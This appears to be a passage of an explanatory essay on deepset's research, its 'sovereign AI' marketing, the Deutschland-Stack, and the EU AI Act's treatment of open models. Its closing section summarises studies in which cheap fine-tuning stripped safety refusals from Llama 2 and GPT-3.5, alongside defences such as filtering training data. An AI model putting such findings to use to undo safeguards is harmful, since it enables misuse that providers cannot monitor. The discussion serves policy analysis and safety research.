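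His research before ChatGPT is much better documented. deepset's *German BERT* (2019) names Pietsch as one of four authors of the company's German language model. They trained it with Google's published code on about 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles, court decisions and news. Training took nine days on a single cloud TPU, Google's specialised chip for machine learning. By listing those sources, deepset disclosed more about its training data than Mistral does today.

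Two years later, *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR* (Möller, Risch and Pietsch, 2021) tested how much German training data helps a model answer German questions. Most question-answering data was in English, so developers who needed German had to translate it by machine or hope that a multilingual model trained on English data would also work in German. For the study, trained annotators wrote 13,722 questions about German Wikipedia passages and marked the answer to each. The researchers used 11,518 questions for training and kept 2,204 for testing, with up to three independently marked answers per test question.

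The models they tested don't write answers. They mark the stretch of a passage that answers the question, and the F1 score measures how well the marked words overlap with the annotators'. It combines precision (the share of marked words that belong to the answer) with recall (the share of the answer that the model marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that marks three words of a six-word answer and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 67%. Before the German training, the German models had been trained on machine-translated questions and the multilingual model on English questions.

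| Model | Parameters | F1 before training on GermanQuAD | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELECTRA base (German) | 110 million | 65.9 | 78.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base (multilingual) | 270 million | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| GELECTRA large (German) | 335 million | 78.8 | 88.1 |
| Human annotators | – | 89.5 | – |

Every model gained between 9 and 13 points. The German and multilingual base models scored almost the same, so the hand-written questions mattered more than whether the underlying model was German. The German model is less than half the size, which makes it cheaper to run. Scores stopped improving after the first 80% of the training questions, or roughly 9,200. A company with a specialised task could afford to write that many, though it would take considerable work.

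German training helped less on other datasets. On XQuAD, an existing multilingual test, it raised the share of answers that at least overlapped with the right one by only about two points, while exact matches fell by more than 13 points. Möller and colleagues attribute much of the drop to annotation style, because their annotators had marked fuller answers and manual checks often showed the model's answers to be as good as the official ones. That is plausible, but it also means that the models learned one dataset's annotation style along with some general skill.

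The other half of the paper is about search, the step that RAG depends on. Möller and colleagues turned part of GermanQuAD into GermanDPR, with 9,275 training questions, each paired with one passage that contains the answer and three similar passages that don't. They used it to train two copies of a German BERT model, one to turn questions into vectors and the other to turn passages into vectors, so that a question's vector would lie close to that of the right passage. When they searched all 2.8 million passages of the German Wikipedia, the right passage was among the top ten for 61% of questions, compared with 47% for BM25, a standard keyword method. A RAG system built on this search would still have lacked the right passage for nearly four questions in ten.

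The German base models also came from deepset, but not from Pietsch. Chan, Schweter and Möller (2020) introduced GBERT and GELECTRA in *German's Next Language Model*, and they thank Pietsch only for "regular sparring" and for helping to maintain FARM, the training framework. The large GELECTRA averaged 74.9 across three German tests, two on spotting hate speech and one on recognising names, compared with 73.2 for a multilingual model with 550 million parameters. Google gave the team access to its chips and credits to use them, so here too an American company paid for part of the work behind a European open model.

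In these papers, open models adapted to a language outperformed the same models without adaptation. Every model in the comparison had public weights, so the papers don't show that open models beat closed ones.

The GermanQuAD scores also give a reason to doubt that fine-tuning a small model is still worthwhile. Without training on any of the hand-written German questions, the large GELECTRA scored 78.8, slightly more than the small one scored after training on all of them. Tripling the size of the model made up for the missing data, and general-purpose models have since grown by far more than that. A company that fine-tunes a small open model today may find that a large closed one does the task equally well without any fine-tuning. The small model would still be cheaper to run, and the company could run it on its own machines.

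## Open models, European independence and the EU AI Act

Governments have the same reasons as a bank to run models on their own machines. European governments also have to consider that closed models usually come from American companies, so an American court or president may one day have a say in whether a European ministry can keep using them. Since 2025, deepset has based much of its marketing on this concern.

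Pietsch's own view is harder to establish. In February 2025, four days after the AI Act's first provisions took effect, deepset announced his Deutschlandfunk interview about what the Act means for European AI companies. No transcript has turned up, so the interview doesn't show whether he supports or opposes the Act. The public argument about Europe comes from deepset and its chief executive, Milos Rusic.

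### What deepset means by "sovereign AI"

deepset's *Building Sovereign AI* (2025) quotes Rusic as saying that "Customizability, deployment flexibility, and Open Source are the cornerstones of Sovereign AI". The reasoning is that an authority able to read and change the code can check what its software does and fix it without waiting for a supplier. If the software runs anywhere, the authority can keep its data in its own data centre. If the authority can also replace the model, no model supplier can dictate terms. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), deepset's Bilge Yücel similarly describes sovereign AI as an organisation's ability to design, deploy and operate AI systems on its own terms.

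Under these definitions, AI can be sovereign wherever the technology comes from. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on American chips on its own premises would qualify. These definitions make sense if the ministry mainly fears leaks or a cancelled contract. But in its post, deepset also promises to protect "national digital independence" and describes a Europe that "takes the lead", and this setup doesn't obviously contribute to either.

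### Haystack and the Deutschland-Stack

deepset often cites the Deutschland-Stack, a planned technology platform for German public administration. According to heise online's *Germany stack*, the digital ministry published a first version in autumn 2025 as an interactive map of technologies and standards, with concrete services to follow by 2028. AI was only a peripheral part of that version, as heise online's *Germany Stack 2.0* later noted.

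deepset's description of Haystack's role has grown stronger over time. In October 2025 the company called it "the reference framework for building AI applications in federal and defense environments". Yet the same post describes frameworks like Haystack as "well positioned to become" certified components, which suggests that they weren't certified yet. By September 2026, deepset (2026) was calling Haystack the designated "AI orchestration standard" in the stack.

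The official standards don't support this. In March 2026 the IT Planning Council, where the federal and state governments coordinate their IT, adopted a list that heise online's *Deutschland-Stack* describes as binding. For AI, the annex, IT-Planungsrat's *Deutschland-Stack* (2026), names four protocols that govern how agents connect to tools, users and each other, but it doesn't name Haystack. The council still has to settle on a format for RAG, Haystack's best-known use. In July the federal audit office, Bundesrechnungshof (2026), was still urging the ministry to get the main standards adopted quickly.

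Most likely, Haystack has an entry on the ministry's map and deepset exaggerates by presenting that entry as a standard. Even for the entry, the only evidence is deepset's own claim. An entry would be a modest endorsement anyway, because the map listed protocols, products and frameworks side by side without a clear hierarchy, as the trade association Bitkom complained in *Deutschland-Stack* (2025). Bitkom wanted the stack to specify what authorities need and leave the choice of product open.

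Still, the government's general policy suits deepset well. In its *Deutschland-Stack* (2026), the digital ministry (BMDS) plans to buy mainly on the European market or develop software as open source, and Haystack is both European and open source.

### The European Commission as a customer

The European Commission is better evidence because it has built a platform, AI@EC, with deepset. Departments use the platform, which is based on the Haystack Enterprise Platform, to create their own AI applications. According to deepset's *AI@EC*, the Commission handles a category of "sensitive non-classified" data that may not leave infrastructure under EU control, which ruled out the public cloud. This rule is an example of the sort of restriction Pietsch described to RedMonk in 2023 without naming a specific one.

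The Commission runs the platform in its own data centres. According to deepset, 68 people build applications, 29 directorates-general run them, and 316 pipelines are "in production or ready for rollout". That is well beyond a pilot, though the last figure includes applications that haven't been launched. About one in 470 of the Commission's around 32,000 civil servants builds applications.

deepset doesn't name the models behind these pipelines. The case therefore shows open tooling at work in a large public institution, but not how much of the work open models do. The officials whom deepset quotes mostly praise easier monitoring, reuse of components and compliance, which a closed platform installed on site might also provide. Openness should matter more later, since deepset says that the Commission can inspect, modify or replace any component. It will need capable staff or contractors for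 that. According to deepset (2026), the Japanese company NTT DATA already provides implementation support.

F13, a text assistant built by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, is a purer example of open tooling. The state built it with Haystack and published it as open source, so other states can copy it without asking deepset or Baden-Württemberg for permission.

### Locally run agents and what they cost

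In autumn 2026, deepset's announcements turned to agents. On 21 October, it presented a blueprint for "self-improving" agents that can run air-gapped (with no connection to outside networks) on NVIDIA's open models and software. Five days later, it announced a cloud offering for classified information with the German security company secunet and the American software company Red Hat. In November, it joined a related project by secunet, NVIDIA and the American hardware maker HPE.

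Other announcements were about cost. deepset's headline on 15 November declared that digital sovereignty now also means economic independence. Agents can be expensive because they call the model repeatedly, typically sending it the whole history of the task each time. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each adding 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last, or 110,000 in total, more than five times as many as if it had read the final text once. (Many providers charge less for text the model has just read, which softens this.)

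deepset offers to make its customers' agents more economical and to build custom models for them. Shortening an agent's history saves money with any model, open or closed, but a customer can train a smaller model for a task more freely if it has the weights. Running that model locally replaces the bill per token with a bill for chips, which a ministry pays even when its agents are idle. Local agents are therefore cheaper only if they have enough to do.

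### Keeping a model and building the next one

Many of deepset's partners in sovereign AI are American. In March 2025, deepset promised customers "full control over their AI workflows" with NVIDIA's enterprise software. That September, deepset (2025) announced an integration with Llama Stack, Meta's software for running models through a standard interface, and Rusic spoke of AI systems "that organizations can truly own".

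Llama Stack is easy to defend because it is replaceable and also works with models from Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Llama models are harder to defend. Five months before the partnership, Meta had released Llama 4 on terms that withhold the rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the EU, and all the Llama 4 models were multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text. A German company that had downloaded Llama 3 could keep running it, but Meta wouldn't license Llama 4 to that company.

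The supplier of an open-weight model can't switch off, alter or reprice a downloaded copy, but still decides whether there will be a better model and who may use it. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so for a European ministry those decisions are made in Beijing or Hangzhou.

The German digital ministry made a similar distinction in a sovereignty scale that it first put out for consultation in 2025. The scale appears in the Föderales IT-Standardisierungsboard's meeting papers, *Unterlagen zur 12. Sitzung* (2026). The table applies the scale to a Chinese open-weight model on a ministry's own servers. The verdicts in the last column are illustrative and don't come from the digital ministry.

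| Level | What it assesses | Downloaded Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Ability to switch | Whether users can move to a comparable alternative with manageable effort | Yes, after testing |
| 1. Operational control | Influence over where data and computing are located | Yes |
| 2. Influence on the supplier | Legal influence, or an active part in the community | Very little |
| 3. Ability to shape | Use of one's own skills to shape the technology | Partly, through fine-tuning |
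| 4. Technology leadership | Majority influence on development or funding | No |
| 5. Full sovereignty | Complete influence | No |

Bitkom objected that a product can reach a higher level without meeting the lower ones, and this model does partly meet level 3 while nearly failing level 2. The ministry uses the criteria only for orientation and has since proposed new ones. But the distinction is common. Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT's *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* also treats the ability to switch, the ability to shape, and influence on suppliers as separate goals.

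Haystack would score higher than the Chinese model, since a Berlin company leads its development and outsiders can contribute. But an orchestration framework is much cheaper to build than a leading model. deepset trained its German BERT in nine days on one chip. Training Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about six million chip-hours on up to 4,096 NVIDIA chips, and it still trails the leading open-weight models.

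Open tools alone are far from enough to make Europe competitive. Open tools and weights can make European companies more productive and give firms like deepset something to sell, but they don't supply the money, chips or researchers needed to train the next model. They do help with know-how, because others can copy published designs. The architecture of Mistral Large 3, from Europe's best-known model developer, closely resembles that of the Chinese DeepSeek V3.

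Europe's dependence on chips is harder to remove than its dependence on models. In January 2025 the American government issued an export rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to several EU countries, including Poland. The government withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect. Chips already in a data centre would have kept working, but they can't be copied the way weights can.

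The Dutch research organisation TNO considers open-source models and European alternatives essential for the Dutch government's digital sovereignty. In *Open and European language models* (2026), TNO also warns that neither "open" nor "European" has an agreed definition. A government that cares about both has to check separately whether a model is open and whether it is European.

### What the AI Act requires of open models

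The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT or Llama, and another for the systems companies build with them. According to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the chapter on models took effect in summer 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

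| Developer's duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

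The first two columns are for models without systemic risk. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties because they already publish a good deal about their models. But weights don't show what a developer trained on or whether it respected copyright, so open-source developers still have duties on both points.

The Act's criteria for open source differ from the Open Source Initiative's. Developers must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but they don't have to publish the training data. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that restrict a model to research or set extra conditions for companies above a certain size. Llama's licence sets such a condition at 700 million users, so Llama doesn't seem to qualify. Developers who charge for access to the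 model also lose the exemption.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model comes to about 3.8 × 10^25, well above it. The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because publishing a dangerous model's weights lets people learn more about it but doesn't make it safer.

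However, compute is a crude measure of danger. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the large Llama model on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this helps only if it identifies the model in time.

A firm like deepset mostly avoids the duties for model developers. Connecting someone else's model to a customer's documents doesn't make deepset the model's provider. Under the guidelines, fine-tuning makes it a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Alpaca's fine-tuning took about 0.03% of the chip-hours Meta used for the underlying model, so deepset's custom models are unlikely to come close to that threshold. However, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product there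 can become responsible as its provider.

The duties for AI systems depend on what each system does. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, such transparency duties are now the main rules start-ups face, because so many of them build on general-purpose models.

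The Act imposes much heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which could include some of deepset's public-sector work. The company promotes Haystack for uses that include handling care applications. A system that assesses whether somebody is entitled to care benefits would probably be high-risk, but one that only finds the relevant regulation for an official might not be. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits assessment. The Act does not cover systems solely for military use.

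The Act also exempts much free and open-source software, but its preamble excludes AI components that their makers monetise through paid support or a platform. Because deepset sells both for Haystack, relying on the exemption would be risky.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to open weights concerns their use by people other than deepset and its customers. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that developers can't recall open-weight models after release, that the models' safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use the models without being monitored.

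A model's refusals come largely from the last stages of its training, and a little more training can undo them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 model with one graphics chip and less than $200. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. Cheap fine-tuning had impressed Pietsch that spring because it let small teams adapt a powerful model, but it also helps anyone who wants to remove the safeguards. Similarly, running a model locally lets a bank keep its files from OpenAI, but it also lets criminals use the model without anyone seeing their requests.

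Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. If that is right, an attack capability that a closed provider restricts today may be available without restrictions in about half a year. Software makers can use the closed model in the meantime to find and fix weaknesses in their products. That may be enough time for a large cloud company but not for a hospital with ten-year-old equipment.

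Defenders of openness reply that a model's risk should be measured against what criminals can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added risk the "marginal risk" and found too little evidence to establish it for most kinds of misuse. If a web search provides the same instructions, restricting the model achieves little. This was a good reply to fears about the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models become able to do things that few people can do and a search engine can't, such as breaking into a network.

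Closed models can lose their safeguards too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can fix such a weakness for every customer at once, while Meta can't do anything about the copies of Llama already on other people's machines.

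A more promising reply is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of a small model. The model then resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. It could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, which is where a RAG system puts the text it retrieves. The method also seems harder to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

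Pietsch's argument to RedMonk concerned what companies gain from running their own models, and it doesn't depend on any view about misuse. It is unclear whether he has answered the misuse objection elsewhere. He could accept much of it without giving up his case, since an assistant for the staff handbook works well on a model far too weak to attack a hospital. The conflict is sharper for deepset's newer business, because agents that work unsupervised on air-gapped networks benefit from the strongest weights available, which critics least want developers to release.
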